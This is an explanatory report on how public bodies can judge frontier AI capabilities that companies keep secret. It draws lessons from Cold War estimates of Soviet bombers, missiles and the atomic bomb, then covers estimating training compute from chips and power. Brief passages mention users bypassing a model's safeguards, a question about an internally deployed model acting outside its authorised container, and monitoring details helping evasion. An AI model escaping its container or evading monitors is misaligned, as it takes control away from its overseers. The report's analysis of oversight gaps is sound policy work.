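# How public bodies can assess frontier AI capabilities held under commercial secrecy

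## What governments need to know and why it is hidden

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models, and their staff work with each new one before anyone outside does. Some of the models' capabilities affect public safety. They can find and exploit software flaws, may help in designing biological weapons, and speed up the research that produces the next model. A public body that must assess these risks (a department, a regulator, an intelligence agency or a state institute) has to judge capabilities that a private firm controls and has reasons not to reveal.

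On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models of theirs had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects information online. The companies made the discoveries "in recent months", according to The Intelligencer's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* (2026), and the US government learned of them because the companies reported them.

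*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists what governments cannot reliably establish about AI that a firm uses only internally: which systems exist, what they can do, how staff use them, and whether the firm follows its own safety rules. These systems produce almost none of the public evidence that a product on the market does, such as user complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and scrutiny from rivals.

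### Capability and elicitation

A model's capability is what it can do when a skilled user tries hard to get it to perform, whether or not it does so by default. Elicitation is the work of drawing out that full ability through better prompts, better tools, extra training and more attempts. Its effect is large enough that forecasters allow for it. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* contains two forecasts for each of three benchmarks, one for an unoptimised agent and one for an agent with improved tools, prompts and supporting software. Apollo treats the first as the conservative forecast.

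Suppose a tester gives a model one prompt and one try to break into a practice server. The model writes an attack that does not run, and the tester records a failure. A second tester gives the same model a terminal in which it can run its code and read the error messages, and lets it start afresh 100 times. If each fresh start independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. An attacker would need only one success, and would see at once which attempt had worked.

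A successful test therefore shows that the capability exists, but an unsuccessful one shows only that this tester did not find it with these tools and this budget. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An official who tries the public version may be testing a more restrained system than the one the staff use.

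Developers have the same trouble with their own models. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached its "critical" cybersecurity threshold and planned to give the strongest of those capabilities to trusted testers first, Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A government with access to everything OpenAI knew in mid-August would still not have known whether Astra had critical cyber capabilities.

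### Why the strongest models stay inside

An undisclosed model is one that its developer uses internally but has not yet announced or released. The term comes from *Under the Radar*, an essay by the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank sympathetic to the Trump administration. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead use "internally deployed" for any model that does sensitive work inside a lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also buy it. They think this category is better for most safety questions. However, undisclosed models' capabilities are harder to judge, because nobody outside the lab can run them.

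Much of the delay before a model's release comes from ordinary engineering. The America First Policy Institute describes staff spending weeks training the model to refuse harmful requests, building infrastructure to make it cheaper to run, and improving its performance on important tasks. Safety testing also takes time, and few people who worry about these models would want less of it.

The other reason is that a strong model is useful to the firm that built it. Anthropic reports, in figures the institute cites, that its staff wrote eight times as much production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as on average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of it. A firm with a tool like that may prefer to keep it to itself for a while. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) suggests that a firm has little reason to give competitors tools that could speed up its own research.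 In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 people in the field gave a clear answer on whether labs would release models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small and records only expectations, and some interviewees pointed to pressures to release, such as the need for revenue and a culture of boasting.

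### How far ahead they are

The America First Policy Institute estimates that, as of early 2026, undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier. The institute gives this figure in a single sentence, without a range, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

Most other numbers measure something slightly different, namely how long a model stays inside:

- OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, as Field and colleagues recall.
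- OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. Outsiders knew of it during those months but could not generally use it.
- Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking ability, for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Their general estimate is "weeks or months".

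A developer can keep a model internal for six months without the model being six months ahead of the public frontier, because rivals' releases advance that frontier in the meantime. The two-month figure is therefore compatible with the longer holding times.

How much a two-month lead matters depends on the pace of progress. The research group Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the same rate, a two-month lead would be about 4 points, a noticeable but modest difference. But progress comes in jumps. In the technical document published with Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) described the model as a "striking leap" over its previous frontier model on many benchmarks. During the weeks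 when only Anthropic's staff had the new model, the gap was probably much wider than the average, and a government would most want to know about those weeks.

Companies never release some of their models. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that appears to be stronger than Mythos 5, then its top model. Axios reported that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily, and the company has no plans to release it. On an internal test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic calls Model 2 one of many exploratory versions, and says it is less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer register the gains. The report was unusually open, but it covered events only up to 15 July, so its information was a month old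 when the public saw it. Safe Superintelligence has never released a model, and the America First Policy Institute says the US government has no visibility into the company.

### What firms keep secret, and their reasons

The secrets that matter most here are a company's model weights, training methods, internal test results and unreleased models. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Training methods are the instructions for making another. Internal test results record what the company has found out about its own system. Companies sometimes keep even the existence of an unreleased model secret.

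Companies have real commercial reasons for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues note that details of how a firm divides its computing power, or which models belong to one family, could reveal its research strategy to competitors and alert them to a new training run well before release. Another reason is distillation, or training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) describes US officials' allegations that Chinese developers distilled American models and then sold subsidised versions in competition with them. One person interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to respond by never releasing their largest models and selling only smaller ones that they had distilled themselves.

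Security is a second reason for secrecy. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a congressional committee in April 2026 about an illicit Chinese campaign to acquire American AI capabilities. In 2023, according to AI Frontiers, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models. Publishing exactly how a company monitors its models would also help anyone trying to evade that monitoring.

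Embarrassment is another reason for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers may withhold evidence because it reveals weak safety practice. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive applies. When a member of Congress asked Anthropic how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, the reply did not address the question, according to a September letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026). It is unclear from the letter whether the reason was security, trade secrecy or embarrassment. Contracts and fear of dismissal keep staff from disclosing the missing information.

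Nearly all of the legitimate reasons for secrecy are reasons not to publish information, and they apply much less to sharing it with an official in confidence. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose short public summaries, with the sensitive detail going to regulators and trusted third parties. However, each copy of a secret held in a government office is another that could be stolen, and a promise of confidentiality does not remove a firm's worry that the regulator will dislike what it reads.

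### Two errors and their costs

A government can miss a capability that exists. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) warns of officials "caught flat-footed" when a lab suddenly announces a powerful model. Defenders who hear late have fewer weeks to repair software before others can attack it. Theft makes this worse, because a foreign service that stole an undisclosed model would have better hacking tools than the people guarding American infrastructure, who would not know what they faced. NDTV reported that in March 2026 Anthropic privately warned the government about Mythos, which was then unreleased. The warning kept officials from being caught unaware in that case, but it was given at the company's discretion.

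Governments can also make the opposite error of acting on a capability that does not exist. A case in which the capability was real shows how much disruption this could cause. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign persons, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using Mythos 5 and its less capable public version, Fable 5, reportedly after learning that users could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. According to the America First Policy Institute, selected trusted partners regained access on 26 June, and the public version stayed under controls until 30 June. A mistaken alarm could cause as much disruption with no benefit. It would also make companies warier of volunteering information, and the US government now relies on voluntary disclosure for much of what it receives.

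Acting on a suspected capability is worthwhile when the probability that it exists is greater than F / (F + M), where M is the harm from missing a real capability and F is the harm from a false alarm. If a miss would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, officials should act at any probability above 10%. Nobody has good figures for M or F, but the formula explains why asking for another week of tests, which does little harm if the alarm is false, requires much less evidence than an export ban. With the same evidence, a government that lowers its threshold will miss fewer real capabilities but raise more false alarms, and only better evidence can reduce both.

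### Who gathers the evidence, and what kinds there are

Four public bodies do most of this work in the United States and Europe. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models, largely by agreement with the companies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, sets and applies the classified threshold for cyber capability under Executive Order 14409, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The EU AI Office, within the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models.

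They can draw on five kinds of evidence:

1. Outside estimates, which are judgements of a hidden capability from traces visible without the holder's cooperation.
2. Confidential submissions, meaning information that a firm gives a public body and that the law or an agreement keeps from the public.
3. Examination, in which officials with a legal right of access inspect a firm's records, systems and staff.
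4. Direct tests, in which the public body runs the model itself.
5. Testimony from insiders, the people who have worked with the model and are willing to talk.

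## How outside estimates failed in the Cold War

For most of the 1950s, American officials had to judge Soviet weapons without being able to inspect them or enter the factories that built them. They had almost no informants in the Soviet missile programme, so they relied on what they could see, hear or photograph without Soviet cooperation. The US government has since declassified many of their forecasts, along with later counts of the weapons, so anyone can now compare the two.

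The most important forecasts were National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgements of the US intelligence agencies. Agencies could record their dissent in footnotes, which are often the most useful part.

### The bomber gap

By 1954 the Soviet Union had built a prototype of a new long-range jet bomber, which Americans called the Bison. That April, US air attachés in Moscow watched from a distance as crews rehearsed for the May Day air show, and counted at least 12 Bisons and perhaps 20. Air Force analysts reasoned that if that many were flying at once, the Soviets might have built 25 to 40. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what followed in detail. Bird and Bird reprint his chapter in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, alongside a once-secret history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter.

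On 13 July 1955, Soviet Aviation Day, the attachés saw ten Bisons fly past, then nine, then nine more. The analysts again assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it flew, so they estimated a fleet of roughly 56. According to a popular explanation, the first ten bombers circled out of sight and returned with eight others, which made 18 aircraft look like 28. Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed this. But the doubling may have been the bigger mistake, because the Soviet air force may have flown every Bison it had. If the whole fleet was 18, counting some aircraft twice made the count about 1.6 times the true number, and the analysts' doubling raised the estimate to about 3.1 times the true number.

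The analysts then projected the fleet's growth. They worked out the floor space of the Fili aircraft plant in Moscow from German wartime photographs, and attachés reported extensions. They assumed that the plant used its space efficiently, ran two shifts, and got faster with practice as American aircraft factories did. They also assumed that the Soviet Union would open a second plant once the first reached its peak. In 1956 the National Intelligence Estimate forecast that within four or five years the Soviet Union would have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. At one point the Air Force expected 600 to 800 Bisons.

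CIA economists led by Ed Proctor tested the Air Force's assumption that the plant built Bisons in batches of ten. They knew how to read Soviet factory markings, and in the attachés' photographs they found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed when the plant had made each aircraft. About as much time had passed between numbers 22 and 24 as between 24 and 31, so the plant had probably not had time to build the missing ones. It built Bisons in batches of five, and its output was about half what the Air Force believed.

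The correct batch size would also have cast doubt on the second plant. A plant building bombers in batches of five had spare capacity, so the Soviet Union had little reason to open another. If the wrong batch size and the nonexistent second plant each doubled the forecast, correcting both errors would reduce it from 500 bombers to 125. The Soviet Union built 93 Bisons before production ended.

Martin Knutson flew the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that began crossing the Soviet Union in 1956. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, he recalled passing over an airfield full of Bison bombers and believing that he had proved the bomber gap. He had in fact photographed the entire fleet. In the usual telling, analysts counted 30 aircraft and multiplied by the number of Soviet bomber bases, and a November 1957 estimate put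 the Soviet fleet at 150 to 250 bombers by 1958, five to eight times the number counted.

The details of this story are doubtful. Knutson did not mention any multiplication, and the airfield he named was probably not the one he flew over. CIA photo interpreters found no Bisons at any of the nine long-range bomber bases that U-2s photographed in July 1956. Even so, analysts cannot estimate the size of a fleet from a count at one base, full or empty, unless they know how the air force distributes its aircraft.

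The July photographs persuaded the White House to refuse the Air Force's requests for more B-52 bombers, but the CIA could not reveal how it knew the old figures were wrong. When it lowered its Bison estimates that November, members of Congress who had never heard of the U-2 suspected the White House had ordered the change to save money.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Late that year, US intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan thinks the Air Force reused the number 500 from its bomber forecast. Analysts had little else to base the number on. They had assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy a long list of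 American targets, and they kept that assumption when they moved from forecasting bombers to forecasting missiles.

By 1959 the programme looked slower. A panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but the Soviet Union made only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace.

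The United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the agencies approved in February 1960, contains the best-known forecast of the missile gap: 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The Board had not found a single launch site in the field that it could confirm. It reasoned from what Soviet planners would want:

1. From the estimated accuracy and reliability of the missile, the Board calculated that 400 to 500 on launchers in mid-1961 would give a very high assurance of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites.
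2. Only a crash programme could produce that many, and the Board saw no sign of one. Some American forces would also survive to retaliate, so Soviet leaders would not think the expense worthwhile.
3. Soviet leaders probably wanted a smaller force, large enough for deterrence and for a pre-emptive attack. At the pace of the test flights, this meant 140 to 200 missiles by mid-1961.

The Board openly called its judgement of Soviet goals the "critical feature" of the estimate, and warned that the calculations were especially sensitive to its assumptions. Anyone who remembered only the number 200 would not have known how much it depended on them.

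Within the range, the Army and Navy expected about 140 missiles, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force expected a number nearer 200. The Air Force also forecast 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963, when the other agencies forecast 350 to 450. The Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was seeking "decisive military superiority" and would not be satisfied with deterrence.

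By August 1960 the agencies could not agree even on a range, so they published three separate forecasts, with 36 dissenting footnotes. For mid-1963 the Army and Navy forecast 200 missiles, the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700. The table, which draws on the declassified estimates and the accounts in Bird and Bird, shows how their figures for 1961 changed.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Army and Navy | State Department | Air Force |
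|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | about 140 | towards 200 | 185 |
| August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | about 50 | between the CIA and the Air Force | about 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | 75–125 | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 |

Later analysis found that there were four launchers in mid-1961, according to Parkinson and Potter. The February 1960 forecast was therefore 35 to 50 times too high.

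### What changed the estimate

In the spring of 1960, a working group of US intelligence agencies reviewed about 95 places where the Soviet Union might have put ICBMs. It could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Roland Inlow, who ran missile analysis at the CIA, thought that a force of 500 missiles would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, and he could not explain why nobody had noticed them. The Air Force's explanation was that the searches had covered too little of the country.

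Both views were reasonable. In June 1961, according to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), analysts still could not tell whether they lacked evidence because their coverage was poor or because there were few missiles. Their main forecast implied 10 to 15 operational launch complexes. If the Soviet Union had scattered ten complexes at random, and intelligence covered a fifth of the likely territory, the chance of seeing none would be 0.8^10, or about 11%. With half the territory covered, it would fall to 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Finding no sites is therefore stronger evidence that few exist when the search has been more thorough, provided that the searchers would recognise a site if they saw one.

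The Corona satellites made the search for Soviet ICBMs thorough. Their first successful mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In photographs from June and July 1961, interpreters identified two ICBM complexes and found that many suspected areas contained none. They could also match the sites to the launch pads at Tyuratam, so they now knew what to look for.

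Evidence from the test range showed why there were so few. The first Soviet ICBM was huge, depended on railways, and could not stay fueled for long. The Soviet Union had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a handful and wait for a smaller missile, which it was now testing. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also reported that Khrushchev's claims about his missiles were a bluff.

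In September 1961, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers in the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. They said that they had good coverage of more than half the territory where deployment was most likely. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50 launchers in mid-1961.

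Even the revised figure was at least two and a half times too high. But the same estimate forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The analysts based this forecast on the launch complexes they had seen or suspected, an allowance for some they had missed, and the time it took to build one. They still believed Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs, but they no longer based their near-term numbers on that belief.

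The agencies had also been right about some things. In September they repeated, with greater confidence, their June estimate of about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of which threatened Europe. The Hyland panel had correctly worked out the weight of the first ICBM, which no one in the West had seen, from radio and radar signals that American equipment picked up during test flights. The large errors were about how many missiles the Soviet Union had built and planned to build.

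### The atomic bomb came early

The opposite error came first. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, much earlier than the CIA had forecast.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes the agency's projections of the first Soviet atomic bomb as becoming more precise but less accurate. In 1946 its analysts expected the bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted that the Soviet Union could have one before 1953 and were "almost certain" that it could not before 1951. By July 1948 they put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. They repeated these dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

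The evidence behind the dates was thin. The 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* said that the project's exact status could not be determined, and it called even mid-1950 only "remotely possible". Its analysts had consulted geologists, published literature and field reports, and learned that the Soviet leadership was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The leadership's worry was evidence of delay in 1947, but it was poor evidence about 1949, because worried leaders may give a project more resources.

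The United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test after it happened, by detecting radioactivity in the air. The National Security Archive recounts that on 3 September 1949 an Air Force weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska for the office that monitored foreign nuclear tests. Six days later the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave President Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific. Burr (2019) notes that Hillenkoetter's first hypothesis, an atomic explosion in Asia, was correct.

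Hillenkoetter later told Congress that the agency had not been surprised, since it had missed by only a "few months". The miss was about ten months from the earliest date in its forecast and nearly four years from the most probable date. (The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* gives a figure of nearly three years for US experts in general.) Air sampling by aircraft had worked very well, but it could detect only a bomb that had already exploded. American officials could not have used it to predict the date of a test while the Soviet Union was building its reactor and making plutonium.

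### Team B and the spending revision

By the mid-1970s the United States had been counting Soviet missile silos by satellite for over a decade, and the main disputes were about the missiles' quality and purpose. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, accused the CIA of systematically underestimating Soviet missile deployment. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, asked the CIA to let independent experts make a competing assessment. William Colby, the agency's director, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in May 1976.

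Sixteen outsiders, in three teams, received the highly classified data that the CIA's own analysts were using for that year's estimate. One team studied Soviet air defences at low altitude and another studied the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet strategy and objectives. "Team B" now usually refers to this third team, whose members already thought that the government was taking the Soviet threat too lightly. The US Navy would not give Team B or the CIA its data on anti-submarine warfare.

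Team B concluded that the CIA had underestimated both Soviet power and Soviet ambition. It thought Soviet leaders rejected mutual deterrence and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It criticised the CIA for assuming that these leaders thought as Americans did, an error analysts call mirror-imaging. It also made specific claims about weapons, such as that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The actual number was 235. On submarine detection, where it lacked data, Team B objected that the CIA had treated the chance of an advanced Soviet programme as zero. That criticism may have been fair, but Team B did not provide a better estimate of the chance.

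Most later reviewers have judged Team B harshly. Raymond Garthoff of the Brookings Institution wrote that virtually all of its criticisms "proved to be wrong", and that its corrections always made the danger look greater. Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms control official, came to the same conclusion about its claims on weapons. Bush himself concluded that the process lent itself to manipulation. Someone leaked the findings to the press soon after the 1976 presidential election, and they became part of the argument for the arms build-up that followed.

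Team B's defenders have a serious case, mostly about strategy. Pipes pointed out that the Soviet Union was building accurate missiles with several powerful warheads each. These missiles suited attacks on hardened silos and were unnecessary for threatening cities, so he inferred that Soviet generals planned to win a war. The historian Derek Leebaert argued in 2002 that Russian sources had since confirmed Team B's main conclusions, and that the CIA conceded the essential points on nuclear strategy when the two sides met in 1976. The CIA's record also needed scrutiny. A 1979 review found that the CIA had been too slow to recognise improvements in Soviet accuracy and the spread of multiple warheads in its estimates.

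Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, pointed out that the two sides were arguing about different questions. Hardly anyone denied that Soviet plans for fighting a nuclear war were offensive. They disagreed about whether Soviet leaders were willing to start one, and Betts saw much more evidence that they wanted to avoid it at nearly any cost. On this reading, Team B was largely right about how the Soviet Union would have fought but drew the wrong conclusion about what it wanted. Joshua Rovner of the US Naval War College thinks the exercise made sense in theory, because outsiders can force analysts to state their assumptions, but he faults the choice of panel. A second opinion is much less useful when the people commissioning it choose reviewers whose conclusions they already know.

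In the same year, the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet national output that went to the military, from 6–8% to 11–13%. Its analysts had concluded that Soviet weapons cost much more to make than they had thought, so the forces they already knew about took up more of the economy. Team B complained that the CIA's 1970 spending figure had been half the true one and still served as a baseline. But the revision did not mean that Soviet forces were any stronger. If anything, it was reassuring, because Soviet industry turned out to be less efficient than the CIA had believed. Anyone who judged Soviet strength by spending would have thought it had doubled, even though the missile count was unchanged.

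### Why the estimates went wrong

Sparse samples caused some of the largest errors, and better sensors largely fixed them. Analysts had seen twenty-eight aircraft at an air show, or a few strips of U-2 photographs across an enormous country, and had to fill in the rest with assumptions. The Corona satellites let them replace many of those assumptions with counts. This worked because bombers and launch sites are large, stay in the open and take a long time to build.

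The samples were misleading as well as small because the Soviet Union chose which aircraft to fly over Moscow. From 1957 its leaders also exaggerated their missile programme, and in February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the country had organised mass production of ICBMs. Proctor and Inlow, two of the CIA's best analysts, accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Satellites eventually exposed the bluff because launch pads are visible from above, but they could not have exposed a false claim about something they couldn't see, such as a missile's accuracy.

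Sensors helped much less with estimates of intention. Analysts kept treating what the Soviet Union could build as evidence of what it would build. In June 1961 the CIA calculated that one large factory working since 1959 could have supplied 125 to 200 ICBMs for operational use. But Soviet leaders had chosen not to deploy the missile widely, and no photograph of a factory could have shown that. Analysts also inferred from the Soviet Union's supposed aim of destroying American targets that it must be acquiring the weapons to do so. Fifteen years later the CIA and Team B had far better photographs but still disagreed about Soviet intentions.

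Budgets also influenced the estimates. The Air Force wanted bombers and missiles of its own, and a large Soviet force was the best argument for them. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, produced the lowest estimates. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. His company stood to gain from a larger Soviet programme. According to Parkinson and Potter, the Air Force also kept a list of suspected launch sites that it did not share with the committee responsible for checking them. The committee's chairman, himself an Air Force colonel, had to request the list formally.

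However, an agency with an interest in the answer can still be right. In June 1961 the Army and Navy were no more impartial than the Air Force, but their estimate of "a few" Soviet launchers was the best in the table. They had good reason to think a large programme would have been detected, because a missile of that size needed so much construction. Better photographs left less room for convenient guesses, but the Air Force's estimate was still well above everyone else's in September 1961.

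Finally, analysts had less to lose from guessing high than from guessing low. In January 1960 Allen Dulles, then director of the CIA, told the Senate that he had lowered the missile forecast. Although the new forecast was still far too high, senators led by Lyndon Johnson spent the day questioning him about why its basis had changed. Hillenkoetter had earlier been made to defend the agency for predicting that the atomic bomb would come later than it did. The Air Force, which predicted 1,450 launchers for 1966, faced no comparable hearing.

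The State Department made the best argument for worst-case figures in June 1961. It wanted the estimate to include the largest force the Soviet Union could possibly have, which it put at 200 launchers. It argued that without this figure, policymakers could not tell which dangers the evidence ruled out. That is a good reason to publish a maximum, but only with a probability attached. State said only that 200 launchers was "definitely less likely" than 100. An official weighing the harm of a missed threat against the harm of a false alarm needs to know whether that means 20% or 1%. Sensors cannot supply such probabilities, so analysts have to state them, and someone has to check them later against what happened.

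By 1967 Johnson was president and had changed his mind. He told a private gathering that satellite photographs had shown that "our guesses were way off" and that the United States had built things it did not need.

### Where the comparison with AI companies breaks down

The most important difference is legal. No American official could order the Fili plant to open its doors. Even aerial reconnaissance was dangerous and diplomatically damaging: Eisenhower suspended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months during the missile controversy, and they stopped for good after a Soviet missile shot one down on 1 May 1960. By contrast, a government can pass a law requiring a company on its own territory to hand over test results, answer questions truthfully, admit inspectors and let officials run its models. If the US government has to guess what an American laboratory has built, that is because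 it has not passed such a law or has not used the powers it has.

Governments can't compel foreign companies as easily as domestic ones. The British government has far less power over a company in California than the US government does, though it can set conditions on doing business in Britain. American officials trying to judge an unreleased Chinese model are much closer to the CIA's position in 1960, and may have to rely mostly on outside estimates.

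Companies are also much worse at secrecy than the Soviet Union was. According to the CIA, the Soviet authorities withheld even the names of the towns beside their test ranges, moved missile equipment at night, and gave missile personnel special addresses so that their telegrams would not reveal where they served. AI companies have to sell products, raise money and recruit staff, and they lose employees to competitors. Outsiders can learn a good deal from this. But a company looking for investors may still exaggerate what its next model can do, and may play it down to a regulator.

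In other ways AI is harder to judge from outside than missiles were. The CIA estimated that a launch complex took 18 to 24 months to build, which gave satellites time to find it. A developer's staff may start using an undisclosed AI model only a few months before its release. A satellite can photograph the data centre that trained the model, but the photograph won't show whether the model can hack into a bank. The central question in 1961 was how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but counting copies of a model is less useful because one copy of its weights is enough to make any number of others.

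Full legal access would not remove all the uncertainty either, because an AI company may not know everything its own model can do. Soviet leaders knew how many missiles they had, so a spy or an inspector could in principle have learned the number from them.

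## Estimating AI capabilities from public traces

Training a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of electricity. An AI company's suppliers and investors see some of this use, and anyone can test the models it sells. Outsiders can use these traces to estimate a model's capabilities in two ways. They can count the company's chips, work out how much computation went into the model, and infer what it can do. Or they can fit a trend to the scores of released models and guess how capable an unreleased one is.

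### From electricity and money to chips

Epoch AI does much of this estimation in public. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) combines companies' statements about power with financial filings, analysts' figures and Epoch AI's own study of data centres.

OpenAI's chip count is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed its electrical capacity, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. An H100 draws 700 watts. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its model database, multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 to allow for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building. That comes to about 1,380 watts per chip, so 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.4 million H100s. Epoch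 estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. This is higher than 1.4 million, presumably because newer chips do more computation per watt. The interval for Google DeepMind is much wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

Securities filings help too, and sometimes another company's filing reveals a developer's spending. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing showed that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX nearly $45 billion over three years for computing capacity, or about $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic confirmed the figures to Techopedia. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter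 of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### From chips to one training run

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a company reports how many chips it used and for how long, Epoch multiplies the chip-time by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation, the share of that speed achieved in practice (typically 30–50% in large runs). OpenAI reported that training its 2020 image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. At 30% utilisation, that is 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

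Epoch prefers to count operations directly when it knows the model's design. For a standard language model, the count is about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model trains on. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

Companies now rarely publish the information needed for either method. When they don't, Epoch can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose training compute it knows, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's score. Epoch gives every compute estimate a 90% interval, which is within a factor of 3 for estimates labelled "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative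 because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

The hardest thing to estimate about a secret model is the share of the company's chips used to train it. Epoch's median estimate for Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100-equivalents. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so the whole fleet, training one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation, would do about 3.7 × 10^27 operations. This is an upper limit for such a run, because Anthropic also has to serve customers and run experiments. Training compute would be 10^27 operations if the model took 27% of the fleet, and 10^26 if it took 2.7%. Epoch has found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, with a similar pattern at other labs, which makes the lower shares more likely. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding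 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, which would narrow the range considerably.

### Anthropic's correction

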